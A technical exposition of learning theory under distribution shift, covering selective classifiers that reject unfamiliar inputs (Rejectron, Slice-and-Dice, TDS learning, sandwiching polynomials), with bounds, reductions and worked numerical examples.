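The square root arises much as in the earlier lower bound. With k candidates, each with probability η/2 under P, rejecting them gives a loss of kη/2 and accepting them gives a loss of 1/k. The adversary makes the two equal by choosing k = √(2/η). The earlier bound, of order √(d/n), goes to zero as the training data grow, but this one doesn't because further examples only repeat the same wrong label.

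### Rejectron with a smaller weight

A smaller Λ brings Rejectron to the same square-root rate. The argument for errors compares h with f:

1. ERM chose h, so h disagrees with no more training labels than f does. If f disagrees with a share η of them, h and f differ on at most 2η of the training inputs.
2. When the search stops, the score of f is at most ε. The test inputs that Rejectron accepts and on which h and f differ therefore make up at most 2Λη + ε of the test set.
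3. The test labels may also differ from f, which adds at most the share of test inputs where they do.

The limit on rejections, by contrast, falls as Λ grows. Every validator that Rejectron uses has a positive score, so it removes more than Λ test inputs for each training input on which it differs from h. There are only n test inputs, so Rejectron rejects at most n/Λ training inputs. By a counting argument like the earlier one, it rejects at most a fraction 2/Λ of the natural test inputs, plus a term that shrinks with more data.

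Ignoring the smaller terms, the two limits are equal when the weight Λ is 1/√η. For η = 0.02, Λ is about 7 and each limit is about 28%. For 100,000 error-free examples, Λ is 100,001.

The guarantee for future inputs has larger constants. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\mathrm{err}_Q\le 2\sqrt{2\eta}+2\tilde\eta+4\varepsilon^*,\qquad \mathrm{rej}_P\le 4\sqrt{2\eta}+4\varepsilon^*,$$

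where

$$\varepsilon^*=4\sqrt{\frac{d\ln(2n)+\ln(48/\delta)}{n}},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{1}{\sqrt{8\eta+(\varepsilon^*)^2}}.$$

This bound depends on η in the same way as the lower bound, but the constants are far apart. If η and η̃ are both 2%, then even with unlimited data the theorem allows an error rate of 44% and a rejection rate of 80%. These limits fall to about 4% and 8% only if the share of wrong labels is 0.02%, or one in 5,000. With 100,000 examples of an interval and δ = 0.01, the ε\* terms add another 29 percentage points to each limit. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that PQ learning may be especially hard on problems where no classifier has a low error rate. Many practical problems are of this kind, so the guarantee is weakest for them.

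### Random noise and the extra examples it costs

In the lower-bound construction, only 1% of the training labels are wrong, but the special number's label is wrong every time. This cannot happen under Massart noise, where the target f belongs to C and the label of each input x is wrong with probability η(x). This probability may vary by input but never exceeds a limit η below one half. The correct label is therefore always the more likely one and can be identified with enough data.

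Consider a classifier g and an input x. If g is right about x, it disagrees with the noisy label with probability η(x). If g is wrong, it disagrees with probability 1 − η(x). Each mistake thus raises the measured error by at least 1 − 2η, which gives

$$(1-2\eta)\cdot\Pr_{x\sim P}[g(x)\ne f(x)]\ \le\ \text{noisy error of } g-\text{noisy error of } f.$$

A classifier whose noisy error is close to the minimum must therefore be close to f. Goldwasser and colleagues use this to clean the labels before running Rejectron. They train a classifier by ERM on N extra noisy examples, use it to relabel the n training inputs, and run Rejectron on the result with the usual weight n + 1. The guarantee is then almost the same as without noise. The number of extra examples is of order

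$$N\approx\frac{d\,n^2}{\delta^2(1-2\eta)^2}.$$

For intervals with n = 100,000, δ = 0.01 and a noise rate of at most 10%, this is about 300 trillion, ignoring constants. At a noise rate of 40%, it is 16 times as large.

The number is so large because all n new labels must be correct. A developer could presumably accept a few wrong ones and use a smaller Λ. If the relabelling is wrong on 0.02% of inputs, the semi-agnostic theorem gives the limits of 4% and 8% mentioned above, but learning an interval would still take hundreds of millions of extra examples.

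In practice, label errors may resemble the lower-bound construction more than they resemble Massart noise. If annotators misunderstand one kind of input, they will mislabel it consistently, and collecting more of their labels won't correct the mistake.

### The joint error

Later work describes noise and changes in the labels with a single number, the **joint error** λ. It is the smallest total error that one classifier in C can achieve on the training and test distributions together:

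$$\lambda=\min_{f\in C}\big(\mathrm{err}_{\text{train}}(f)+\mathrm{err}_{\text{test}}(f)\big).$$

Chandrasekaran and colleagues split λ into λ_train and λ_test, the training and test errors of the classifier that achieves the minimum. They break ties by choosing the classifier with the smallest training error. In the lower-bound construction, λ_train is 1% and λ_test is zero. λ can be large even when neither distribution is difficult on its own. In the earlier example of twelve alternating points, one threshold fits all the training labels and another fits all the test labels, yet λ is at least 5/6.

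*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) describes λ as encoding the unknown relationship between the training and test distributions, which a learner cannot discover without test labels. For example, let P and Q both be uniform from 0 to 10, and let the training target be the interval from 3 to 6. At test time, the numbers between 5 and 6 may have kept the label 1 or changed to 0. If they changed, λ is 10%, all of it in λ_test. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so whichever label it predicts between 5 and 6 could be wrong for 10% of Q. It could reject that stretch, but the labels might equally have changed elsewhere, so only rejecting everything would be safe.

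Methods that cannot reject inputs also depend on λ. According to *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), classical domain adaptation results bound the test error by λ plus a measure of the distance between the two input distributions. If the learner may reject the whole test distribution when that distance is too large, these results give an error of at most 2λ plus a small term.

For a PQ learner, λ_train does more damage than λ_test, because Q can concentrate on the inputs whose training labels were wrong. Klivans and colleagues note that a learner limited to a rejection rate of r cannot guarantee an error rate below the order of λ/r. If the learner in the lower-bound construction may reject only 1% of P, the adversary can restrict Q to two of the ten numbers, one of which is special. The learner can reject one of them and must label the other, so its expected error rate is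 25%, although λ is still 1%. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove a sharper upper bound in terms of λ_train and λ_test for known types of training distribution.

Predicting quantities instead of classes requires a further assumption, because a single label can then be arbitrarily large. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) shows that limiting the average squared test label is not enough to make the excess error arbitrarily small. Suppose one test input in a million has the label 1,000 and the rest have 0. The average squared label is 1, and a predictor that always answers 0 has an average squared error of 1. Making the large label larger and correspondingly rarer leaves both averages unchanged. Limiting the average of any higher power of the label's size, such as its cube, rules this out.

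### When the target changes

The main guarantee does not cover a target that changes between training and use. Suppose a new law bans a type of image that was legal when annotators labelled the training data. If the training data determine the old label of these images, all classifiers that fit the data label them acceptable. The zero-error rule and Rejectron with its usual weight therefore accept them, and if spammers send only these images, the error rate is 100%. The learner may not be able to detect the change from the unlabelled images, because they could look the same if the law had not changed.

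Rejectron with a smaller weight offers some protection if the new rule also belongs to C. The new rule then counts as the target, and the old labels that contradict it count as noise. If the banned type made up 0.02% of the training images, then η is 0.02% and η̃ is zero. With Λ = 25 and enough data, the error rate is at most 4% and the rejection rate under P is at most 8%. When many test images are of the banned type, a validator that matches the new rule gains far more on the test images than it loses on the few training images it contradicts, so Rejectron rejects the banned images. But if the banned type made up 10% of the training images, the theorem only guarantees an error rate of at most 89% and puts no limit on rejections.

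The developer also has to guess η in advance to choose Λ, and can't tell from unlabelled data whether the guess was too low. If the developer knows the rules have changed, relabelling the affected training images is a much better solution.

### Which groups the rule rejects

Even when all the assumptions hold, the limit on rejections under P is only an average. If a group makes up a share g of P, its rejection rate can be as high as the overall rate divided by g. For example, under the earlier guarantee that Rejectron rejects at most 4.5% of P, it may reject up to 22.5% of a group that makes up 20% of P. The guarantee sets no limit for a group that makes up less than 4.5% of P or is missing from the training data.

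Goldwasser and colleagues argue that rejection could still benefit such groups, because refusing to answer may do less harm than a wrong answer. They also list ways it could hurt these groups. Developers may use rejection instead of collecting representative data. The classifier may withhold correct answers or single out people who would prefer to remain anonymous. Wrongly treating an input as suspicious can also be as harmful as mislabelling it.

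The effect of a rejection depends on what happens next. A patient whose scan goes to a radiologist may lose only some time. But if an automatic identity check leaves a face unclassified, the person may be locked out, just as if the check had given the wrong answer, so replacing errors with rejections does little for the group.

A developer who knows each input's group can at least compare the groups' rejection rates before release and collect more labelled examples from the groups the rule rejects most often.

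## How hard the rejection rule is to compute

Rejectron also relies on an ERM oracle, whose task is NP-hard even for some simple classes. One example is the class of three-term **DNF formulas**, such as the diagnostic rule "(fever and cough) or (fever and recent travel) or (positive test)". Each term requires certain attributes to be present or absent, and the formula assigns 1 if at least one term holds. An ERM oracle for this class would learn three-term formulas and return one of the same form. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), no polynomial-time algorithm can do this unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem efficiently.

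The same formulas are easy to learn if the learner may return a different kind of rule. A three-term formula assigns 1 exactly when, for every way of choosing one condition from each term, at least one of the three chosen conditions holds. It is therefore equivalent to a list of statements of the form "a or b or c", all of which must be true. With 100 attributes there are at most 8 million such statements. A learner can start with all of them and delete those that are false for some positive training example.

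So a hard ERM problem doesn't imply a hard learning problem, and PQ learning might not need the oracle. Kalai and Kanade asked where PQ learning falls in difficulty between two standard problems, PAC learning and agnostic learning. Both assume that P equals Q. PAC learning also assumes error-free labels, while agnostic learning allows any errors in the labels and requires the learner to do almost as well as the best classifier in C. They found that PQ learning is as hard as a third problem, which Kalai, Kanade and Mansour had defined in 2012.

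### Reliable learning

Some applications must avoid one kind of error almost entirely. A spam filter, for example, may let some spam through but should hardly ever discard a real message. Let D be a distribution over labelled inputs (x, y), with no restriction on how the labels arise, and let

$$\mathrm{false}^+(h)=\Pr[h(x)=1,\ y=0],\qquad \mathrm{false}^-(h)=\Pr[h(x)=0,\ y=1].$$

Among the classifiers in C with no false positives, let opt₊ be the lowest rate of false negatives. A positive **reliable learner** returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier h with

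$$\mathrm{false}^+(h)\le\varepsilon,\qquad \mathrm{false}^-(h)\le \mathrm{opt}_+ +\varepsilon .$$

A negative reliable learner does the same with the two kinds of error swapped. A class is reliably learnable if it has efficient learners of both kinds.

Suppose the numbers 3, 4, 6 and 7 have label 1 and the number 5 has label 0. ERM over intervals returns [3, 7], which makes one error. A positive reliable learner has to leave out 5, so it returns an interval such as [3, 4] and misses two positives.

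In practice, a developer can approximate a reliable learner with an ordinary one, for example by giving the negative examples much more weight or by predicting 1 only where the classifier is most confident.

### Slice-and-Dice

Kalai and Kanade use reliable learners to decide what to reject. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier c on the labelled inputs from P.
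2. Slice the inputs into those that c labels 0 and those that c labels 1.
3. In the 0-slice, build an artificial dataset. Half of it comes from P, with the correct labels, and half comes from Q, with every input labelled 1.
4. Run a positive reliable learner on this dataset, and reject every input in the slice that the resulting classifier labels 1.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the test inputs that are left. Stop when the new classifier flags less than a fraction ε/2 of them, or when they make up at most a fraction ε of Q.
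6. Treat the 1-slice in the same way, with the labels reversed and a negative reliable learner.

If a slice contains less than a fraction ε of P, the algorithm rejects the whole slice. Slicing allows a single classifier from C to act as a distinguisher, which fails on the four-point example without slicing.

In the first interval example, the target is [3, 6], and the training inputs are 1, 2, 7 and 9 with label 0 and 3.5, 4 and 5.5 with label 1. Let c be the interval [3.5, 5.5], and let Q produce 5, 5.8 and 8 equally often. The 0-slice contains the four negative training inputs and the test inputs 5.8 and 8. No interval contains both 5.8 and 8 without also containing 7, so the learner needs two rounds. It might flag inputs from 5.6 to 6.5 in one round and from 7.5 to 8.5 in the other. The 1-slice contains the three positive training inputs and the test input 5. Every interval that contains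 all three positives also contains 5, so the algorithm accepts 5.

Rejecting 5.8 prevents an error, but rejecting 8 is unnecessary, because every interval that fits all seven labels assigns 0 to 8. The learner for the 0-slice never receives the positive examples 3.5, 4 and 5.5, so nothing rules out a small interval around 8. Rejectron would have accepted 8. Slice-and-Dice needs only a weaker oracle, but it is somewhat less precise outside P.

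### Why a reliable learner is enough

In the 0-slice, every artificial example labelled 0 comes from P and is negative. The target f therefore has no false positives on the dataset, and it flags every remaining test input that c mislabels. The only wrong labels are the 1s on negative test inputs, and a positive reliable learner tolerates this kind of noise.

The learner's classifier may miss only slightly more of the examples labelled 1 than f does, so it flags at least as many of the remaining test inputs as f, up to a small tolerance. If it flags less than an ε/2 fraction of these inputs, then at most slightly more than an ε/2 fraction can be truly positive, and the algorithm can safely label all the remaining inputs 0.

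The limit on rejections follows from the number of rounds. Each round removes at least a fraction ε/2 of the remaining test inputs, so there are at most M = (2/ε) ln(1/ε) rounds. Kalai and Kanade set the learner's tolerance so that the inputs rejected in each round that c had correctly labelled 0 make up at most a fraction ε/M of P, which adds up to at most ε over all rounds. The algorithm may also reject positive inputs from P that c had mislabelled as 0, but these are rare because c is accurate on P.

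To keep the total error rate on Q and the rejection rate on P below 10%, the proof uses ε = 2.5% for each slice. That allows up to 295 rounds per slice, and each call to the reliable learner has a tolerance of about 0.004%. The running time is polynomial, but such a small tolerance would require many examples.

### From PQ learning back to reliable learning

Kalai and Kanade also prove the converse, so no weaker oracle than a reliable learner could be enough in general. Given a PQ learner and labelled examples from an arbitrary D, they build a positive reliable learner:

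1. Treat the negative examples as the training inputs from P, all labelled 0.
2. Treat the positive examples as the test inputs from Q, and remove their labels.
3. Run the PQ learner to get a selective classifier.
4. Predict 0 where the selective classifier predicts 0. Predict 1 where it predicts 1 or rejects.

The labels in D may be arbitrarily noisy, but PQ learning needs a target in C. The best classifier without false positives, c\*, can serve as the target because it labels all the negative examples 0. A false positive of the new classifier is an input from P that the PQ learner rejected or labelled 1. Both are rare if the PQ learner also limits its errors on P, which it can do by mixing inputs from P into the test set. A false negative is a positive example that the PQ learner labelled 0. Either c\* also labels it 0, which adds at most opt₊ to the error, or the PQ learner made an error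 on Q relative to c\*.

PQ learning and reliable learning are therefore equally hard, up to polynomial factors. This is surprising because reliable learning involves no distribution shift, no unlabelled test inputs and no rejection.

### Parities are easy and conjunctions are probably hard

A parity function outputs 1 when an odd number of selected bits are 1. Adding two inputs bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, therefore adds their labels in the same way. For example, if 1100 has the label 1 and 0110 has the label 0, then 1010 must have the label 1. Kalai and Kanade's PQ learner accepts x exactly when x is a sum of training inputs, which Gaussian elimination can check quickly. If x is not such a sum, half of the parities that fit the training data label it 1 and half label it 0. The learner's rule is therefore the zero-error rule for parities, and it makes no errors under any Q.

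It also rejects few inputs from P. In any sequence of d-bit inputs, at most d are not sums of earlier ones. The chance that the next input is not such a sum never rises as the sequence grows, so after n training inputs it is at most d/(n + 1). With 100 bits and 10,000 training inputs, the expected rejection rate on P is below 1%.

This method fails when some labels are wrong, because each error carries into every sum that uses that label. No efficient algorithm is known for learning parities from noisy labels, and some cryptographic systems rely on none existing. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) still listed the problem as open in September 2026. If learning parities from noisy labels is hard, PQ learning is strictly easier than agnostic learning.

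Kalai and Kanade cite further evidence of this gap from Kanade and Thaler (2014). For majority functions on d bits, a reliable learner needs about 2^√d time, while the known agnostic learners need time exponential in d. For 100 bits, ignoring smaller factors, that is about a thousand steps compared with 10³⁰.

Conjunctions, the rules that require several attributes at once, are easy to PAC learn, since the learner can start with all attributes and delete any that a positive example lacks. But an efficient PQ learner for conjunctions would give an efficient PAC learner for DNF formulas with many terms, as follows:

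1. By the equivalence, the PQ learner gives a positive reliable learner for conjunctions.
2. If a DNF formula with s terms produced the labels, no single term has false positives, because any input that satisfies a term has the label 1.
3. At least one term covers a fraction 1/s of the positive inputs. The reliable learner must do nearly as well as this term.
4. Its classifier is slightly better than guessing, and boosting, a standard method of combining many weak classifiers, turns such classifiers into an accurate one.

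With ten terms and equally many positive and negative inputs, at least one term covers at least 10% of the positives. A classifier that assigns 1 only to the inputs that term covers is wrong on at most 45% of inputs, compared with 50% for guessing.

The difficulty is all on one side. Conjunctions are easy to learn while avoiding false negatives, so in Slice-and-Dice only the 0-slice causes trouble.

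The same argument applies to **halfspaces**, another name for linear classifiers. The inputs outside an intersection of halfspaces form a union of halfspaces, just as the inputs that satisfy a DNF formula form a union of conjunctions. Klivans and colleagues note that nobody knows an efficient PAC learner for intersections of even two halfspaces. Under suitable cryptographic assumptions, learning intersections of polynomially many halfspaces takes subexponential time, which is far more than polynomial.

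### Whether learning DNF formulas is still an open problem

Leslie Valiant posed the DNF problem in 1984, and Klivans and colleagues still called it open in May 2026. AI systems solved many old problems in theoretical computer science that autumn. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) describes OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts on 372 major open problems. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the theoretical results in that release, lists 40 groups of papers in theoretical computer science, but none of the titles concerns learning DNF formulas. No efficient learner seems to have appeared elsewhere by early December 2026, although one could be easy to miss among so many new results. This absence is weak evidence that the problem is hard, because the model solved under 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it, and DNF learning may not have been one of them.

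Later in October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of statements of the form "a or b or c". Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time at least 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. Many hardness results depended on this. For example, *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026) used the randomised version of the hypothesis to show that formulas without negations take more than polynomial time to learn if the learner must return a negation-free circuit of limited size. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is deterministic, so it refutes the randomised version too. The learning result may still be true, but that proof no longer supports it.

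The evidence that DNF learning is hard relies on different assumptions. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie (A survey on Quantum learning for Classical concepts)* (2026) describes Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz's result that an efficient DNF learner, even one that returns another kind of classifier, would yield an efficient way to certify that random k-SAT formulas have no solution. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) derives hardness from certain local pseudorandom generators. These stretch a short random string into a longer one that looks random, and each output bit depends on only a few input bits.

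The new SAT algorithms can certify that a formula has no solution, but not in polynomial time. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as a polynomial factor times

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

If we ignore constants and use base-2 logarithms, the exponent for a million variables is still about 97% of n. The assumption behind the DNF result rules out only polynomial-time algorithms, so the refutation does not contradict it.

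### Rejecting the whole test distribution instead

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* set a goal that looks easier. In **TDS learning**, the learner also receives labelled inputs from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, but it accepts or rejects Q as a whole. With high probability, two conditions must hold:

- If the learner accepts, its classifier has an error rate of at most ε under Q.
- If Q equals P, the learner accepts.

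A TDS learner is allowed to reject all of a hospital's scans because 10% show a new disease, whereas a PQ learner is allowed to reject only a small share of the familiar ones. Any PQ learner can be turned into a TDS learner. The TDS learner runs the PQ learner to get h and S, estimates how much of Q falls outside S, and rejects Q if that share is clearly above ε. Otherwise, nearly all of Q is in S and h makes few errors there, so the TDS learner can accept Q.

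Klivans and colleagues proved in May 2026 that, conversely, for learners that work for every P, an efficient TDS learner for a class gives an efficient PQ learner for the same class. If the TDS learner accepts, its classifier works on nearly all of Q and there is nothing to reject. The case where it rejects is difficult because it rejects the test set as a whole, without identifying which inputs are unfamiliar.

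The first step is to turn this verdict into a test for single inputs. Suppose the learner examines m test inputs at a time and rejects a batch from P at most 1% of the time and a batch from Q at least 2% of the time. If the inputs in a batch from P are replaced one by one with inputs from Q, the probability of rejection rises by at least one percentage point over the m replacements, so some replacement raises it by at least 0.01/m. A new input x can then be tested by putting it in that place and filling the other places with samples from P or Q, as they were at that step. The learner's verdict on this batch is a very weak distinguisher between x coming from P and x coming from Q. With m = 1,000, its advantage may be about one in 100,000.

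### Why ordinary boosting fails

Boosting normally strengthens a weak distinguisher by giving more weight to the inputs it gets wrong and training another one. Here, reweighting replaces P and Q with new distributions P′ and Q′. If the TDS learner rejects Q′, it yields another weak distinguisher and the process continues. If it accepts Q′, it returns a classifier that is accurate under Q′ instead of a distinguisher.

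That classifier may be useless under Q. Suppose Q′ puts 99% of its weight on inputs that make up 1% of Q. A classifier with an error rate of 1% under Q′ could be wrong on all the other inputs, which make up 99% of Q.

Klivans and colleagues instead split the inputs into regions, adapting martingale boosting, a method Long and Servedio introduced in 2005. They run the TDS learner on P and Q restricted to each region, without changing the relative weights. If a classifier's error rate is at most ε in every accepted region, it is also at most ε over all of them combined.

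A **branching program** with T levels defines the regions. Each input starts at the first level. At each level, a weak distinguisher moves the input one step to the right if it looks like a training input and straight down otherwise, with a correction that keeps the two moves balanced overall. Inputs from P drift to the right. Different inputs' paths can merge, so the program has only about T²/2 nodes, whereas a tree with T levels could have 2^T leaves.

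An input stops in one of these situations:

- **Few inputs from P reach the node.** The PQ learner rejects the region, which adds little to the rejection rate on P.
- **Few inputs from Q reach the node.** The PQ learner accepts the region with an arbitrary label, since errors there add little to the error rate on Q.
- **The TDS learner accepts at the node.** The PQ learner accepts the region and uses a majority vote of the classifiers from several accepting runs.
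- **The input reaches the last level.** The PQ learner accepts inputs on the right half and rejects those on the left half.

The drift at each level is about 1/m, so the program needs on the order of m² ln(1/ε) levels before the drift outweighs random movement. For m = 1,000 and ε = 1%, this is about 4.6 million levels and 10 trillion nodes, ignoring constants. The reduction is polynomial but too large to be practical, so it is useful for what it implies about hardness.

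TDS learning, PQ learning and reliable learning are now known to be equally hard when P is arbitrary. An efficient TDS learner for conjunctions would therefore solve the DNF problem. Researchers previously didn't know whether halfspaces had an efficient TDS learner, even when all inputs are some distance from the boundary. Conjunctions are a special case of such halfspaces, so requiring this distance probably doesn't help. The existing efficient algorithms for Gaussian or uniform P need their assumptions about P unless DNF learning turns out to be easy.

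The reduction also works with imperfect labels. When the joint error is λ, it turns a TDS learner with an error rate of order λ into a PQ learner with a rejection rate of order r and an error rate of order λ/r, plus small terms. This matches the lower bound given earlier.

### Asking for the labels of chosen points

The hardness results assume that the learner sees labels only for inputs drawn from P. With **membership queries**, the learner can also ask for the correct label of any point it chooses. Klivans and colleagues show that this makes halfspaces efficiently PQ-learnable for every P and Q. The learner must make all its queries before it sees the test inputs.

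A halfspace through the origin in k dimensions labels inputs +1 on one side of its boundary and −1 on the other. The unit vector w is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the positive side. All inputs have length 1, and the **margin** of an input x is its distance from the boundary, |w·x|. The learner estimates w by querying the labels of random points from a Gaussian centred at the origin, multiplying each point by its label and averaging the results. Multiplying by the label puts every point on the positive side, so the average points in the direction of w.

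If the estimate ŵ is within γ/3 of w, then ŵ·x and w·x differ by at most γ/3 for every input x. The learner accepts x if |ŵ·x| is at least 2γ/3, and predicts the sign of ŵ·x. With γ = 0.3, it accepts x when |ŵ·x| is at least 0.2. The true value w·x then has the same sign and is at least 0.1 from zero, so the prediction is correct. The learner also accepts every input with a margin of at least 0.3.

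Under an arbitrary P, all inputs may lie very close to the boundary, and this procedure would then reject everything. To avoid this, the algorithm first applies a **Forster transform**, a linear map followed by rescaling every point to length 1, which spreads the training inputs about equally in all directions. Halfspaces through the origin remain halfspaces through the origin after the transform. In the new coordinates, the average of (w·x)² is at least 1/(2k) for every direction w. Since (w·x)² is at most 1, at least a fraction 1/(4k) of the points have a margin of 1/(2√k) or more. If too many points lie in a lower-dimensional subspace for such a map to exist, the algorithm works inside that subspace first.

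The full algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Find a Forster transform for the training inputs that are left.
2. Estimate w in the new coordinates, mapping each query back to the original space to get its label.
3. Remove the training inputs that the resulting classifier accepts.

Each round removes at least a fraction 1/(4k) of the remaining training inputs, so after 4k ln(2/ε) rounds at most a fraction ε/2 of the original inputs remain. A test input goes through the same transforms and classifiers in order. The first classifier to accept it labels it, and if none accepts it, the learner rejects it.

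With high probability, the algorithm correctly classifies every input it accepts, whatever Q is, so it doesn't need the unlabelled test inputs. It also meets Rivest and Sloan's requirement to make no errors and reject few inputs from P. The exponential lower bound in *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when queries must lie within a limited distance of the origin. A halfspace whose boundary misses the origin can require queries much further away.

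The number of queries is polynomial but large. In ten dimensions, with ε = 2% and δ = 1%, the constants in the proof give 184 rounds of about 11 million queries each, or roughly two billion labels, though these constants are probably larger than necessary. More fundamentally, someone must be able to label the chosen points. A simulator could do this for a physical system, but a random point in image space looks like static, so a moderator can't decide whether it is explicit.

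## Efficient rejection when the training distribution is known

The hardness results above concern learners that must work for every training distribution P. If P is a standard Gaussian, or uniform over all strings of k bits, the learner can exploit P's shape and, for many classes, needs no ERM oracle. In 2024, Goel and colleagues gave the first efficient PQ learners of this kind in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*. Even for halfspaces under a Gaussian P, every earlier PQ learner took time exponential in some power of the dimension k.

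### Halfspaces through the origin

Take two halfspaces through the origin, and let θ be the angle between their directions, the unit vectors w perpendicular to their boundaries. In the plane that contains both directions, they disagree on two opposite wedges, each of angle θ. A standard Gaussian is equally spread in all directions, so

$$\Pr_{x\sim P}[\text{the two halfspaces disagree}]=\frac{2\theta}{2\pi}=\frac{\theta}{\pi}.$$

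A halfspace with a low error rate under P must therefore point in nearly the right direction. *Efficient Testable Learning of Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (2023) notes that this is not true for every distribution. In the earlier four-point example, P produces only u and −u, and two halfspaces almost 180 degrees apart can agree on both. According to *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, the formula holds up to constant factors for any log-concave P with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction.

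The PQ learner has two steps:

1. Run ERM on labelled inputs from P to get a direction ŵ. With enough data, the true w is very likely within a small angle α of ŵ.
2. Reject x if two directions within α of ŵ give it different labels. Otherwise predict the label that ŵ gives.

The second step needs no search, because such a pair of directions exists only when x is close to the boundary relative to its length:

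$$|\hat w\cdot x|\le \sin(\alpha)\,\lVert x\rVert .$$

If w is within α of ŵ, the learner makes no errors under any Q. The reason is the same as for the zero-error rule, with the set of directions near ŵ replacing the version space.

The rejection rate under P is about 0.8·α·√k, because a Gaussian input in k dimensions has a length of about √k and ŵ·x is standard normal, with density at most 0.4. In 100 dimensions, a rejection rate of 1% requires α to be about 0.00125 radians, or 0.07 degrees. The halfspace from step 1 must then have an error rate of at most 0.04% under P, so a learner that may reject 1% of inputs needs roughly 25 times as much data as one that may mislabel 1%.

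This learner uses no test inputs, although the interval example showed that learners in general need them. In that example, the adversary hid a tiny positive interval where no training input fell. The adversary can't do this with a halfspace through the origin when P is Gaussian, because such a halfspace assigns 1 to half of the inputs, so the training data contain plenty of both labels.

### When the boundary misses the origin

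A general halfspace assigns 1 to x when w·x exceeds an offset t. If t is large, positive inputs are rare under P and the training labels may all be 0. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* uses the offset t = √k to show that the previous method breaks down. Two halfspaces with this offset that face in opposite directions differ on at most 2e^(−k/2) of P, which in 100 dimensions is about 4 in 10²², so no realistic dataset could distinguish them. But every input more than √k from the origin is positive for one such halfspace and negative for another. About half of all Gaussian inputs are that far out, and rejecting wherever plausible halfspaces disagree would reject them all.

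Goel and colleagues therefore distinguish two cases by counting the training labels.

If both labels are reasonably common, the learner can estimate the direction w and the offset t. It finds w by the same averaging that the learner with membership queries uses, then picks the t with the fewest training errors. It rejects x if two halfspaces close to this estimate disagree about x, again without using any test inputs.

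If one label is extremely rare, the learner predicts the common label everywhere. This is nearly always right under P, but Q might produce only inputs far out in the direction w. The learner doesn't know w, so it has to guard against such inputs in every direction, and for this it needs the test inputs. It rejects test inputs until high powers of v·x have a limited average over the accepted ones, for every direction v. Markov's inequality then bounds the errors. If h is always 0, for any whole number m,

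$$\mathrm{err}_Q\ \le\ \frac{\mathbb E_{x\sim Q}\big[(w\cdot x)^{2m}\,\mathbf 1[x\in S]\big]}{t^{2m}} .$$

For a tolerance of 10%, the proof allows the numerator to be up to 4,000 times its Gaussian value. With t = 5, about 3 in 10 million inputs from P are positive. Setting 2m = 24 then limits the error rate to about 2% for any Q.

To control the 24th power in every direction, the filter has to handle all polynomials of degree 12. Each has 646,646 coefficients in ten dimensions and about 4 quadrillion in 100. The running time is k^{O(log 1/ε)}, which is far better than exponential in k but still impractical for high-dimensional data.

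### Sandwiching polynomials

For richer classes such as DNF formulas, the learner usually has no direction to estimate, and the hard part of Rejectron is searching the class for competing classifiers. Using polynomials can avoid this search. A polynomial of degree ℓ in k variables has at most about k^ℓ terms, and its average is a weighted sum of the terms' averages, which a learner can estimate from samples.

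Two polynomials **sandwich** a classifier f with labels 0 and 1 if

$$p_{\text{down}}(x)\le f(x)\le p_{\text{up}}(x)\quad\text{for every input } x,$$

and the gap between them is small on average under P. In the L1 version, the average of p_up − p_down is at most ε. In the L2 version, the average of its square is at most ε. The sandwiching degree of a class is the lowest degree that is enough for all its classifiers.

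For example, let P be uniform over strings of 100 bits, and let f equal 1 when the first 20 bits are all 1, and 0 otherwise. The product of the first ten bits is a polynomial of degree 10 that is never below f, because it equals 1 whenever f does. The constant 0 is never above f. The average gap between these two polynomials is 1/1,024, or about 0.1%.

The L2 version is stricter because squaring gives large gaps more weight. A gap of 100 on one input in 10,000 adds 0.01 to the average gap but 1 to the average squared gap.

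The inequalities hold for every input, so they hold under Q as well. This allows a learner to limit disagreement without finding a classifier that disagrees. A standard measure of how much a shift matters is the **discrepancy distance**, the largest change between P and Q in how often two classifiers from C disagree:

$$\sup_{c,c'\in C}\Big|\Pr_{x\sim P}[c(x)\ne c'(x)]-\Pr_{x\sim Q}[c(x)\ne c'(x)]\Big| .$$

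URejectron's search for a pair of classifiers resembles this definition. In *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024) instead fix the learner's classifier h and test whether any f in C could disagree with h much more often under Q than under P. The test compares the average of each low-degree product of coordinates under the two distributions, and does the same for each product multiplied by h(x). The averages involving h(x) are called Chow parameters, which are unrelated to Chow's rule for rejecting inputs with low confidence.

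To see why this is enough, consider the inputs where h predicts 0 but f is 1:

1. Their share of Q is the average of (1 − h)·f, which is at most the average of (1 − h)·p_up.
2. If all the averages match, the average of (1 − h)·p_up is nearly the same under P.
3. Under P, it exceeds the average of (1 − h)·f by at most the average gap.

The same argument with 1 − p_down covers the inputs where h predicts 1 and f is 0. Together, the two arguments show that h and f disagree at most slightly more often under Q than under P. The learner knows neither f nor its polynomials, but when the average of every product matches, so does the average of every polynomial built from those products. The certificate therefore covers every f in C at once. This method replaces Rejectron's explicit competitors with a set of averages that limits their disagreement.

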